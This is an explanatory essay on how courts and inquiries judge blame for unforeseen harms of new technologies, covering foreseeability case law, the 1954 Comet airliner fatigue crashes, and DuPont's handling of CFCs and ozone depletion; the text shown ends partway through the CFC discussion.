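# Historical precedents for blame over unforeseen harms of new technologies

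## What it means to call a harm unforeseeable

Foreseeability is the test that courts, and most people outside them, use to decide whether someone should answer for an accident. A company usually has a defence if it could not have foreseen the harm, but little defence if it could have and did nothing. The test is harder to apply to new technologies because nobody has much experience of them. When an airliner breaks up in flight or a drug injures the people who take it, the maker often says that nobody could have foreseen it, and courts, public inquiries and regulators then have to decide whether that is true. In the 1950s and 1960s, British judges worked out several of the concepts used to decide this, in cases about accidents with glass ampoules, furnace oil and a paraffin lamp.

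### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

A harm is unforeseen if the maker did not expect it, and unforeseeable if no careful maker could have expected it with the knowledge and tests available at the time. The difference matters because a company that never looked for harms can truthfully say that it expected none. Courts therefore consider constructive knowledge as well as actual knowledge, which means they treat a maker as knowing whatever it should have known.

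The harm in the Court of Appeal case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) clearly passed this stricter test. Two men went into a Chesterfield hospital for minor operations on 13 October 1947, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, so that the needle would not pick up germs from the outside of the glass. Phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous and examined every ampoule for cracks before using it, but he did not know that an ampoule could have invisible cracks.

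The judges measured him against the competent anaesthetists of 1947, most of whom would not have known of the danger either. The profession in Britain first read of it in a textbook published in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". Psychologists now call this error hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows it happened. He added that a hospital which continued the practice after the textbook appeared could not complain if a court found it negligent. Constructive knowledge therefore depends on the date, and the use of phenol that counted as misadventure in 1947 would have been negligence a few years later.

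### Negligence, strict liability, defects and warnings

Donoghue v Stevenson, a 1932 case reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Duty of Care I*, helps explain the main kinds of legal claim. A woman drank from a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her. She alleged that it held the decomposed remains of a snail, which nobody could detect until she had drunk most of the contents. She had bought nothing from the manufacturer, so she had to base her claim on carelessness.

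Negligence is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable harm. In the ginger-beer case, Lord Atkin said that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts which they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbour, and he used "neighbour" broadly enough to include the drinker at the far end of the supply chain. A bottler is negligent if he leaves empty bottles in a yard full of snails and fills them unwashed, but not if a snail gets through even though he washes and inspects every bottle as well as anyone knows how.

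Strict liability removes that defence. The drinker has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect made her ill, but not that anyone was careless, so even a careful bottler has to pay. Defenders of strict liability usually argue that the bottler can spread the cost over the price of every bottle, whereas the drinker bears her illness alone. Many legal systems now apply strict liability to products. Some of them excuse a producer when the science of the time could not have revealed the defect (the development-risk defence), which makes foreseeability relevant again.

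A defect can lie in a single item or in the whole product line. The snail in the bottle is a manufacturing defect, because that one bottle differs from what the bottler meant to sell. If every bottle is made as planned but the glass is too thin for the pressure of the drink, any of them may burst, and the defect is in the design. Courts find design defects harder to judge because they have to compare the product with a safer one the maker could have built, and ask what it would have cost.

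A maker is at fault for failure to warn if it does not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Suppose the ginger beer keeps fermenting in a warm room, and no affordable bottle can withstand the pressure. The bottler may still be entitled to sell it, but has to tell people on the label to keep it cool. The duty to warn can also continue after the sale. If the bottler receives reports of burst bottles in July, it cannot rely on what it knew when it printed the labels in March.

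Lawyers disagree about whether these general rules are enough for new machines. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law are as ready for generative AI as they were for earlier inventions, and that legal change in response to technology should be rare and modest. Even on his view, a judge has to decide what the maker of something new ought to have known about it.

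### Blame, liability and compensation

Blaming a maker is a moral judgment, and holding it liable is a legal one. Compensating an injured person is a separate decision that need not involve the maker at all. A society can impose any of these without the others. A bottler who fills dirty bottles but happens to poison nobody has behaved badly but owes nothing, because nobody was injured. Strict liability makes a careful bottler pay for an injury even though nobody blames him. New Zealand has gone further since 1974, with a public scheme that compensates people injured in accidents regardless of fault.

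Roe ended with no blame, no liability and no damages. Denning acknowledged the natural feeling that the two men should have compensation, but he would not stretch the meaning of negligence to provide it. If hospitals had to pay for everything that went wrong, he thought, doctors would "think more of their own safety than of the good of their patients". This concern about incentives is a fair argument against calling Dr Graham negligent, but a much weaker one against paying the men from some other fund, which the court had no power to set up.

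### How the description decides the answer

Whether anyone could have foreseen a harm depends on how one describes it. Anyone who sells drugs can foresee that a new one might cause "some injury". Predicting "birth defects", which is narrower, takes some knowledge of what passes from mother to child. Nobody could have predicted "these limb defects from this drug" before the first cases. If the broadest description were enough, no maker could plead that a harm was unforeseeable, whereas nearly every maker could if courts insisted on the narrowest. Courts usually require only that the maker could have foreseen the kind of harm, not its extent or the precise way it came about.

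Two decisions, two years apart, show the rule applied in favour of one defendant and against another. The earlier is *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as The Wagon Mound, which the Privy Council heard on appeal from New South Wales. On 30 October 1951, the crew of the ship Wagon Mound carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it spread to a wharf where a ship-repair firm was welding. The firm's works manager stopped the work, asked the manager of an oil company's wharf whether it was safe to continue, and resumed after being reassured. Two days after the spill, molten metal ignited cotton waste floating on debris, and the burning waste set the oil alight. The fire badly damaged the wharf where the firm was working. After hearing extensive evidence, including some from a distinguished scientist, the trial judge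 found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn when spread on water.

That finding did not help them under the rule then in force, which came from the 1921 case Polemis. The rule made a careless person liable for every "direct" consequence, foreseeable or not. In Polemis, stevedores had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship.

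The Privy Council rejected the rule as both unjust and illogical. It seemed unjust that a slight act of carelessness causing trivial, foreseeable damage should make a person liable for every disaster that follows. The logical problem appears if an unforeseeable oil fire burns the property of two neighbours and the oil also dirties one neighbour's slipway, as anyone could have foreseen. Under the old rule, only the neighbour with the dirty slipway could recover for the fire, although both suffered the same fire damage. Viscount Simonds remarked that "after the event even a fool is wise", and the judges held that the damage must be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

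The House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) reached the opposite result. One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, covered by a canvas tent and surrounded by lighted paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The younger boy knocked it into the hole, where escaping paraffin vaporised and exploded. Flames rose about thirty feet, and he fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts dismissed his claim for that reason.

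All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed, because a child playing with a paraffin lamp may well get burned, as this child did. Lord Jenkins pointed out that on the lower courts' reasoning a boy who tipped a lamp over himself and set fire to his clothes could recover damages, while a boy whose lamp exploded in his face could not. Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable". Lord Reid's remark is the most useful for a new technology. He said that the cause was "a known source of danger" and that it was no defence that the lamp had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

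Both results seem sensible, but neither judgment contains a method for choosing how broadly to describe the harm. The Sydney court could have called it "damage to a wharf from spilt oil", which would have made the fire a variant of the fouled slipways. The Edinburgh accident looks unforeseeable if one calls it an explosion, as most of the Scottish judges did. Jolley v Sutton, an English case about an abandoned boat, shows how far judges can differ on the same facts. A council left the boat beside a block of flats for over two years. Two teenagers propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them, seriously injuring his spine. O'Hanlon (1998), in *Law report*, records that the Court of Appeal found the council negligent but not liable for the injury. Two years later, according to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, the House of Lords held it liable. It is easy to foresee that children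 will be hurt while meddling with a derelict boat, but harder to foresee that a boy will be crushed under one he has jacked up. Viscount Simonds had hoped that the new test would simplify the law, but according to the law-journal note *Remoteness of damage in negligence*, that hope "has failed dismally".

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on the evidence as much as on how the harm is described. The Sydney fire was held unforeseeable in 1961. The owners of two ships damaged in it then brought their own claim, and in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966) the Privy Council held the fire foreseeable and they won £81,000 between them. Lord Reid explained that the wharf owners in the earlier case had a reason not to argue that the ship's engineers should have expected a fire. If the engineers should have expected it, so should the wharf owners' own manager,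 who had resumed welding over the oil, and in New South Wales at that time a claimant who was partly to blame recovered nothing. The shipowners did not have this difficulty. On their evidence, ships' officers would have thought a fire very unlikely but possible.

A remote possibility of harm had not been enough in Bolton v Stone, a 1951 case about a woman struck by a cricket ball in the road. Batsmen had hit balls into that road about six times in 28 years, and the chance of one hitting anybody was so small that the club could reasonably ignore it. But the Privy Council held that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for some good reason, such as the expense of removing it. Stopping the oil would have cost nothing, and the spill was both an offence and a waste of oil, so even a small risk of fire called for action. How likely a harm must be before a maker has to guard against it therefore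 depends on what the precaution costs. The two Sydney judgments together also show that when a court calls a harm unforeseeable, it is ruling on the evidence that the parties chose to bring.

### Five questions

A verdict alone, then, is a poor guide to whether a maker's excuse was a good one. Five questions help to test it in each case:

1. Was this kind of harm known anywhere? The relevant knowledge is the state of the art, meaning the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, which may be well ahead of what the industry customarily did.
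2. Could an available test have shown it?
3. When did the first warning reach the maker? An early warning is the first credible evidence of a harm that reached the maker or was open to it, and it usually comes long before proof.
4. What did the maker do next?
5. Who judged it, and what did they hold?

Roe shows that the answers can conflict. British anaesthetists generally did not know about invisible cracks, but some hospitals and the laboratory that made the anaesthetic already stained the disinfectant a deep colour. The defence conceded that a deep stain, which the doctor could have requested from the nurse in one sentence, would probably have revealed the leak. Dr Graham had never heard of the precaution, and the only British paper on storing ampoules in disinfectant that anyone could trace did not mention it. He had no warning before the accident, so he had ignored nothing. The Court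 of Appeal cleared him, though a stricter judge could have given more weight to the existing use of dye.

The eight cases that follow run from those in which the excuse held, through those in which it failed, to software and learned systems.

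## The de Havilland Comet crashes of 1954

The Comet, made by the British firm de Havilland, was the first jet airliner in passenger service. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) began flying it on 2 May 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people, and the government appointed a judge, Lord Cohen, to hold a public inquiry with three technical assessors. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) identified metal fatigue as the cause of the first crash and a possible cause of the second, and found nobody negligent.

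### Metal fatigue and the pressurised cabin

Repeated loads can break metal even when each is much smaller than the metal could carry once. Engineers call this fatigue. A tiny crack starts at a weak point, such as the edge of a rivet hole, and grows a little each time the load returns. The part may look sound for most of its life, then tear suddenly when the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. The higher the stress (the force on each square inch of metal), the fewer loadings the part survives. Steel can endure low stresses indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally cannot, so every flight uses up some of an aluminium aircraft's life.

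Stress is also uneven across the cabin. Air pressure inside stretches the skin all the way round. The skin cannot carry this tension across a window opening, so the tension passes round the sides and concentrates at the corners. Engineers call this a stress concentration. It is worse at a sharp corner than at a gentle curve, and a bolt hole near the corner increases it further. A cabin can therefore be strong on average but still have a few small spots where the stress is close to the metal's limit.

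Pressurised airliners already existed, but the Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as its rivals. To keep passengers comfortable, it held the cabin air at up to 8¼ pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, about 50 per cent more than usual. Each flight stretched the skin once on the way up and relaxed it on the way down. Designers had begun to worry about fatigue in wings, which gusts bend many times in one flight. According to Cohen, they did not realise until about the middle of 1952 that a cabin might need its own precautions against fatigue.

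### De Havilland's tests

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and twice its working pressure without failing. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times working pressure and tested it to twice working pressure. It built two cabin sections, 26 and 24 feet long, and pressurized the front one about thirty times to between one and two times working pressure, and another 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure.

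De Havilland did not intend even the 2,000 loadings as a fatigue test. The firm and the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness requirements, both believed that a cabin that survived double its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. De Havilland also trusted tests more than calculations. Its engineers estimated the stress near the window corners at 28,000 pounds per square inch, less than half the roughly 65,000 at which the alloy breaks. But this was an average over two or three inches of skin, and they did not try to calculate the peak because they thought no method was reliable enough.

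Expert opinion shifted after the Comet entered service. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, learned of the problem through a government committee on military transports. In June 1953 the Board proposed that cabins should withstand 15,000 loadings at one and a quarter times the working pressure. The extra quarter allowed for differences between cabins built to the same drawings.

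De Havilland began its own test the next month, at roughly the working pressure rather than a quarter above it. It applied about 16,000 more pressure cycles to the front section it had already loaded to double the working pressure. By September the section had withstood some 18,000 cycles in all, and the test ended when the skin failed from fatigue at the corner of a window. De Havilland took the result as proof of an ample margin, since it was aiming for a life of 10,000 pressurised flights and no Comet had then made more than about 800.

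### The losses off Elba and Naples

A Comet had already broken up in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian inquiry blamed either the gusts or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in them.

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, or Yoke Peter, left Rome for London in good weather. About twenty minutes later a radio message from the aircraft stopped in mid-sentence, and the aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

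BOAC suspended its Comet services and set up a committee with the manufacturer and the Board. The committee considered fatigue, but mainly in the wing, where cracks had just appeared on a prototype under test. It also considered a burst cabin but suspected the window panels more than the structure around them. De Havilland's designers still thought that the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin. The committee decided that fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications, including steel plate around the turbines to contain a broken blade, although no blade had ever failed.

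On 5 March the Air Safety Board, a separate body that advised the minister, told him that nobody had found the cause. It could not rule out a cause common to the Elba and Calcutta crashes, but it recommended a return to service because it considered that everything humanly possible had been done. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, G-ALYY or Yoke Yoke, left Rome for Cairo and crashed near Naples at about the same stage of its climb as Yoke Peter. All 21 people aboard died. Yoke Yoke had made only 900 pressurised flights. BOAC stopped flying the Comet at once, and the minister withdrew its certificate of airworthiness on 12 April.

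### The water tank at Farnborough

The investigation passed to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government research centre directed by Sir Arnold Hall. On 18 April Hall decided to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure. His engineers enclosed a third Comet, G-ALYU or Yoke Uncle, in a tank, filled both tank and cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failure would do limited damage, whereas a cabin pressurised with air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. Withey (2019), a metallurgist at the University of Birmingham, says in his lecture *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* that the rig simulated a two-hour flight in five minutes.

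Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights before it went into the tank. After 1,830 more simulated flights in the water, or 3,060 in all, the cabin split from the corner of a window. Using strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, engineers then estimated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the window's edge, over four times the general stress in the skin. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of Yoke Peter's cabin roof containing two windows for radio aerials. Experts found signs of fatigue there too, at a bolt hole near a corner of one of the windows.

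The Board's chief technical officer, Walter Tye, doubted that fatigue could have destroyed two aircraft so much earlier than Yoke Uncle failed. Percy Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, did not find the difference surprising. He said that at high stress the lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of at least nine, and that the lives of these three aircraft differed by a factor of little more than three.

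De Havilland's test section was harder to explain, because it had lasted 18,000 cycles. It probably lasted that long because it had been heavily loaded beforehand. At double the working pressure, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, while most of the skin around it stretched only elastically. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. Working pressure then produced less stress at those corners than it would have in a new cabin, which protected the places where cracks would start. No production Comet had been through this overload, and Yoke Uncle had never taken more than one and a third times its working pressure.

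Cohen's assessors called this at least a partial explanation. They also noted that the section's windows were close to a stiff bulkhead that closed its open end, which may have changed the stresses around the windows. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the long test life mostly to the overload and calls the reuse of the section a "significant misstep".

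### What the Cohen inquiry held

Cohen found that Yoke Peter crashed because of "structural failure of the pressure cabin brought about by fatigue". The sea off Naples was too deep for salvage, so he said only that Yoke Yoke may have failed in the same way.

Cohen cleared the designers of each criticism. They had followed "what was then regarded as good engineering practice", and given what was known at the time, he could not blame them for relying on the static test or for making little use of strain gauges. Harper told the inquiry he knew that the earlier overload might have lengthened the test section's life, but had thought the margin so large that this did not matter for the aircraft then flying. Cohen accepted this as reasonable. Factory workers had found small cracks near Yoke Peter's aerial windows and drilled holes at their ends to stop them spreading. Cohen held that this was the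 wrong treatment for such a highly stressed area, but he excused it because he had already excused the firm for not knowing about the stress.

He took the same view of the decision to resume flights. When the two boards gave their advice, only one Comet accident was unexplained, and neither Britain nor other countries normally grounded a whole type after one unexplained loss. The experts had dealt with every danger they could think of. He concluded that "no blame can be attached to anyone".

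### Whether de Havilland should have known

Engineers knew about metal fatigue long before the Comet crashes. According to the assessors' note to the inquiry, they had studied it for over a hundred years, and the principles for designing against it were simple and widely known. Aircraft designers were slower to consider it, and Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) write that those of the 1930s gave it little or no thought. But Withey mentions fatigue in military aircraft during the Second World War, and Cohen refers to transport aircraft whose wings had failed unexpectedly early because of turbulence. According to TIME's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, counsel for the Crown opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's earlier novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner.

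As in the Edinburgh lamp case, whether the harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described. When de Havilland designed the Comet, fatigue failure of an aircraft structure was plainly foreseeable, but no one is known to have predicted fatigue failure of a pressure cabin after a thousand flights.

De Havilland's best-known defence is that it exceeded the requirements of its day, and a letter in the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Readers letters* still makes that argument. The defence is correct for static strength but weaker for fatigue, because the FAA points to a British rule of 1948 that required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure in the main structure to be "extremely remote". The Comet did not meet that standard, although the rule gave designers little help because it prescribed no test. The extra margin in static strength testing also did some harm. The later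 fatigue test would probably have given a more accurate result if the firm had loaded its test section only to the required one and a third times the working pressure.

Withey offers better support for the firm. He applied a formula for crack growth that Paris and Erdogan published in 1963:

da/dN = A(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here da/dN is the crack growth per cycle, a is the crack length, Δσ is the stress range, and A and m depend on the material. From the Farnborough test data he put m at 5 for the Comet's alloy, which means that a 50% higher stress makes a crack grow more than seven times as fast. A copy of the fracture surface showed a starting defect about 1.5 millimetres long at the bolt hole, probably hidden under the bolt head. He calculated a life of 1,272 flights, and Yoke Peter made 1,290. The close match overstates the method's accuracy, since similar cabins vary so much and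 he knew the answer in advance. But it is plausible, as he concludes more broadly, that the science of the early 1950s could not explain how high stress and small manufacturing defects combined.

De Havilland could have measured the cabin's life directly, however, without that science. Filling a cabin with water was already the normal way to test it to failure, and Farnborough had its tank running within two months of Hall's decision. At five minutes per simulated flight, a new cabin would have reached 3,060 cycles in about 255 hours, and the results would have been decisive. The Press's *Comet Inquiry* (1954), a New Zealand newspaper report, records Walker's evidence that Farnborough would probably not have let an aircraft with the Naples Comet's flying time keep flying. Asked for the maximum safe life of such a fuselage, he replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all."

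The test would have used up a complete cabin, and nobody in the industry was yet asking for such a test. Cohen judged de Havilland largely by the good practice of its time. A court that judged the firm by the state of the art might have been stricter, especially as Cohen concluded that designers could make wider use of existing methods for calculating stress.

The firm had one early warning, the crack at the window corner in September 1953, but it was easy to discount at the time. Even if the weakest Comet had only a ninth of the test section's life, it should have lasted 2,000 flights, and no Comet had made half that many. After the Elba crash, the test result deserved to be reconsidered because an aircraft had broken up in clear weather and the only cabin tested for fatigue had failed at a window. Harper also knew that the test section's history might have made it last longer than a cabin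 in service would.

The verdict is therefore weakest on the decision to resume flights. The advisers did not know the cause of the crash, and the navy was still raising wreckage. They did not yet have most of the front of the cabin, which reached Farnborough in mid-April. In their favour, nobody expected to recover so much from the sea, and a longer grounding would have been expensive, unlike stopping the oil in Sydney Harbour. But general practice is a poor reason to fly an aircraft as novel as the Comet after an unexplained break-up.

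### Openness and new rules

De Havilland helped to build the tank and repaired Yoke Uncle's cabin so that testing could continue. It argued at first that the stress estimate was unreliable, but it accepted Farnborough's finding on the cause. Cohen wrote that the firm, BOAC and the Board had helped in every way they could, and that all parties had shown a genuine desire to find the truth.

The public heard a similar story from TIME, which reported that British science had explained the disasters "without excuse or coverup", and from a newsreel, Learning on Screen's *Testing the Comet* (1954), which presented the investigation as a remarkable feat of scientific detection. Both praised the investigators more than the manufacturer, so they are only indirect evidence about de Havilland's reputation. De Havilland's openness probably helped it escape blame, but did not save its lead in the market.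 The Comet returned to airline service only in 1958, as the Comet 4, and the Boeing 707 entered service that October.

Certification changed sooner. During the inquiry, the Board announced that it would require tank tests of complete cabins and at least two airframes of each new type, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, a 1956 British rule also prohibited fatigue tests on cabins already used in strength tests, the mistake de Havilland had made. The firm promised thicker skin and redesigned windows. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows that cracks still formed in a later model with rounded windows, starting at rivet holes instead.

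Designers also became less willing to rely on predicting how long a part would last. De Havilland had used the "safe-life" approach, which sets a period during which a critical part should not fail. Boeing and others built "fail-safe" structures, in which other parts can take over the load and barriers stop cracks from spreading. Modern rules combine the two approaches and assume that some damage will occur between inspections. Cohen did, however, let manufacturers keep inspecting their own aircraft under the Board's supervision, and how far a regulator should rely on the manufacturer became an issue again with the Boeing 737 MAX.

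## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For about half a century manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They turned out to destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. No public inquiry judged the makers of CFCs as Lord Cohen's inquiry judged de Havilland. In 1974 two chemists first explained how CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Almost nobody blames the makers for what they did before then, but DuPont, the largest of them, is more open to criticism for its conduct over the next fourteen years.

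### A safer refrigerant

Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are toxic and two can burn, and a leak at night could kill people in their beds. In 1928 Frigidaire, then part of General Motors, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley, who had already developed leaded petrol, to find a replacement. He and his colleagues chose dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12. Midgley introduced it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and DuPont formed a joint company to make it.

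The candle trick showed that the gas had the two properties the chemists wanted, since it neither poisoned Midgley nor caught fire. More careful tests supported this result. Midgley's group exposed guinea pigs to the gas, and the US Bureau of Mines exposed dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs to high concentrations for weeks and found it remarkably harmless. These were sensible tests for the known hazard, a leak in a closed room, and CFC-12 probably saved many lives.

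Nobody tested what happened to CFCs in the atmosphere. In 1930 there was little reason to, because each refrigerator held only a small, sealed charge. The quantities grew after the Second World War, when manufacturers began using CFCs as the propellant in spray cans, which release all their gas by design. By 1972, the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds a year, according to DuPont's estimate.

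### How CFCs destroy ozone

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms, whereas ordinary oxygen has two. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, which is between 7 and 31 miles up (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). Ultraviolet light there splits ordinary oxygen into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules to make ozone. Other reactions turn ozone back into oxygen, and the amount of ozone depends on the balance between its formation and destruction.

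Most gases that people release at ground level never reach the stratosphere. Rain washes some out, and others react with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule that breaks down many pollutants in the lower atmosphere. CFCs hardly dissolve in water or react with hydroxyl, and the sunlight that reaches the ground cannot break them up. This stability lets them last for decades in the open air, and it is also much of the reason they are safe to breathe. Although their molecules are several times heavier than air, winds mix them through the lower atmosphere and slowly carry them into the stratosphere.

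High in the stratosphere they meet stronger ultraviolet light, which the ozone below would otherwise have absorbed. The destruction then takes three steps:

1. CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl
2. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off a molecule of CFC-12. The chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming another molecule of ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a more stable compound. This is why a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can affect the whole ozone layer.

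### What anyone could have known before 1974

Some of the relevant chemistry was known before spray cans came into use. In 1930, the year of Midgley's demonstration, the British scientist Sydney Chapman explained how sunlight makes ozone, and laboratory chemists showed later that decade that chlorine speeds up its breakdown. But nobody had a reason to think that chlorine was reaching the stratosphere. The idea that a trace gas could control the ozone layer became prominent only around 1970, when Paul Crutzen showed that small amounts of nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone by a cycle like the one above. Harold Johnston then warned that the exhaust of supersonic airliners might destroy ozone in this way.

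People also didn't know that CFCs were building up in the air. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented a detector that could find them at a few parts per trillion. On a voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, he found CFC-11, a common propellant, in the air all the way. The amounts suggested that nearly all of the gas ever released was still there. Lovelock thought it would be useful for tracing the movement of air. When he and his colleagues published the measurements in *Nature* in 1973, they wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". This was reasonable as a remark about breathing them, but they didn't have the evidence to rule out every other hazard. Lovelock had a strong incentive to notice a danger in his own discovery, so his missing it is good evidence that a careful manufacturer could have missed it too.

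Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's results and wondered where the gas would eventually go. He and Mario Molina, who joined him in 1973, looked for ways the lower atmosphere might remove CFCs and found none that mattered, which left breakdown by ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. They published the resulting chlorine cycle in *Nature* in June 1974. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently worked out that chlorine could destroy stratospheric ozone, but they were considering chlorine from rockets and volcanoes.

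The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the signal for action on CFCs to 1974, but allows that "some may argue that important clues were missed earlier". The best candidate is the question of where the gas went, which a manufacturer could have asked without knowing any ozone chemistry. DuPont did ask it in 1972, when it invited other producers to fund research on what happened to CFCs in the environment, though the proposed research concerned smog and effects on plants and animals rather than the ozone layer.

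The excuse is therefore sound for most of this period. Before Lovelock's measurements, a manufacturer would have had to guess that the gas was accumulating and then connect it with research in a field unrelated to refrigeration. One could fault the industry for releasing so much of such a durable substance without finding out where it went, but few people in 1960 would have expected a manufacturer to find out. By 1972 the necessary facts were available, and Rowland and Molina put them together within two years.

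### DuPont's response, 1974 to 1988

Late in 1974 DuPont told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. It repeated the pledge in newspaper advertisements the next year. The industry argued that ozone depletion by CFCs was an untested hypothesis and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. It also sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British meteorologist who held that human activity was too small to harm the atmosphere.

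Aerosol sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because pumps, roll-on sticks and hydrocarbon propellants could replace them. Many American consumers switched before the law required it, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson abandoned CFC propellants in 1975. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone in 1976, though it suggested waiting up to two years before regulating. The European Environment Agency dates the US ban on CFCs in aerosols to 1977, several years before most of Europe acted. The US government announced the ban that year and issued the final rules in 1978, which exempted some essential uses and did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam.

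The pressure then eased. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting total CFC production in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, showed little interest in the proposal, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around the same time. Demand for CFCs in other uses kept growing.

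In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted anything like it. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but the data processing had marked them as suspect. The cause turned out to be clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from the stable compounds that normally hold it, and when the sun returns in spring the chlorine quickly destroys ozone.

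The ozone hole gave new urgency to international talks already under way. In 1986 the Alliance and DuPont dropped their opposition to international limits, and on 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Its first version required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries more time. The parties accurately said that they were taking "precautionary measures", since scientists flying through the ozone hole that month were still collecting the measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine.

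Three US senators then reminded DuPont of its pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts in emissions. Eleven days later an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, by roughly 2 or 3 per cent since 1969. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely, which went well beyond what the treaty required. Governments strengthened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and industrial countries stopped almost all production by 1996.

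### Whether DuPont waited too long

The case against DuPont rests largely on the standard of proof in its pledge. The firm promised to act on credible evidence, but it decided for itself what was credible and in practice came close to requiring a measured loss of ozone. That was a poor test because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and by the time anyone could measure the loss, the atmosphere already held enough of them to continue the damage into the next century. The European Environment Agency likewise observes that when effects appear long after exposure, decades of harm are set in motion before anyone can stop it.

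DuPont's defenders can reply that the evidence was contested. The National Academy estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to more than 16 per cent in 1979 as chemists measured the reactions better, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 per cent by 1984. A manager reading these reports in 1984 could reasonably have thought that the problem was shrinking. CFCs were also much harder to replace in refrigerators than in deodorant, since the obvious alternatives were the gases that had made earlier refrigerators dangerous. The company also changed course within nine days of the 1988 panel's report.

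The defence is strong on how large the harm would be but weaker on whether there would be any, because all of those estimates predicted some ozone loss. In the second Wagon Mound case, the court weighed even a small risk against the cost of removing it. By that test, the 1974 paper and the confirmation that soon followed were reason enough to stop using CFCs in spray cans, where the precaution was cheap. Ending their use as refrigerants immediately would have been expensive and possibly dangerous, so a firm could defend waiting for better evidence.

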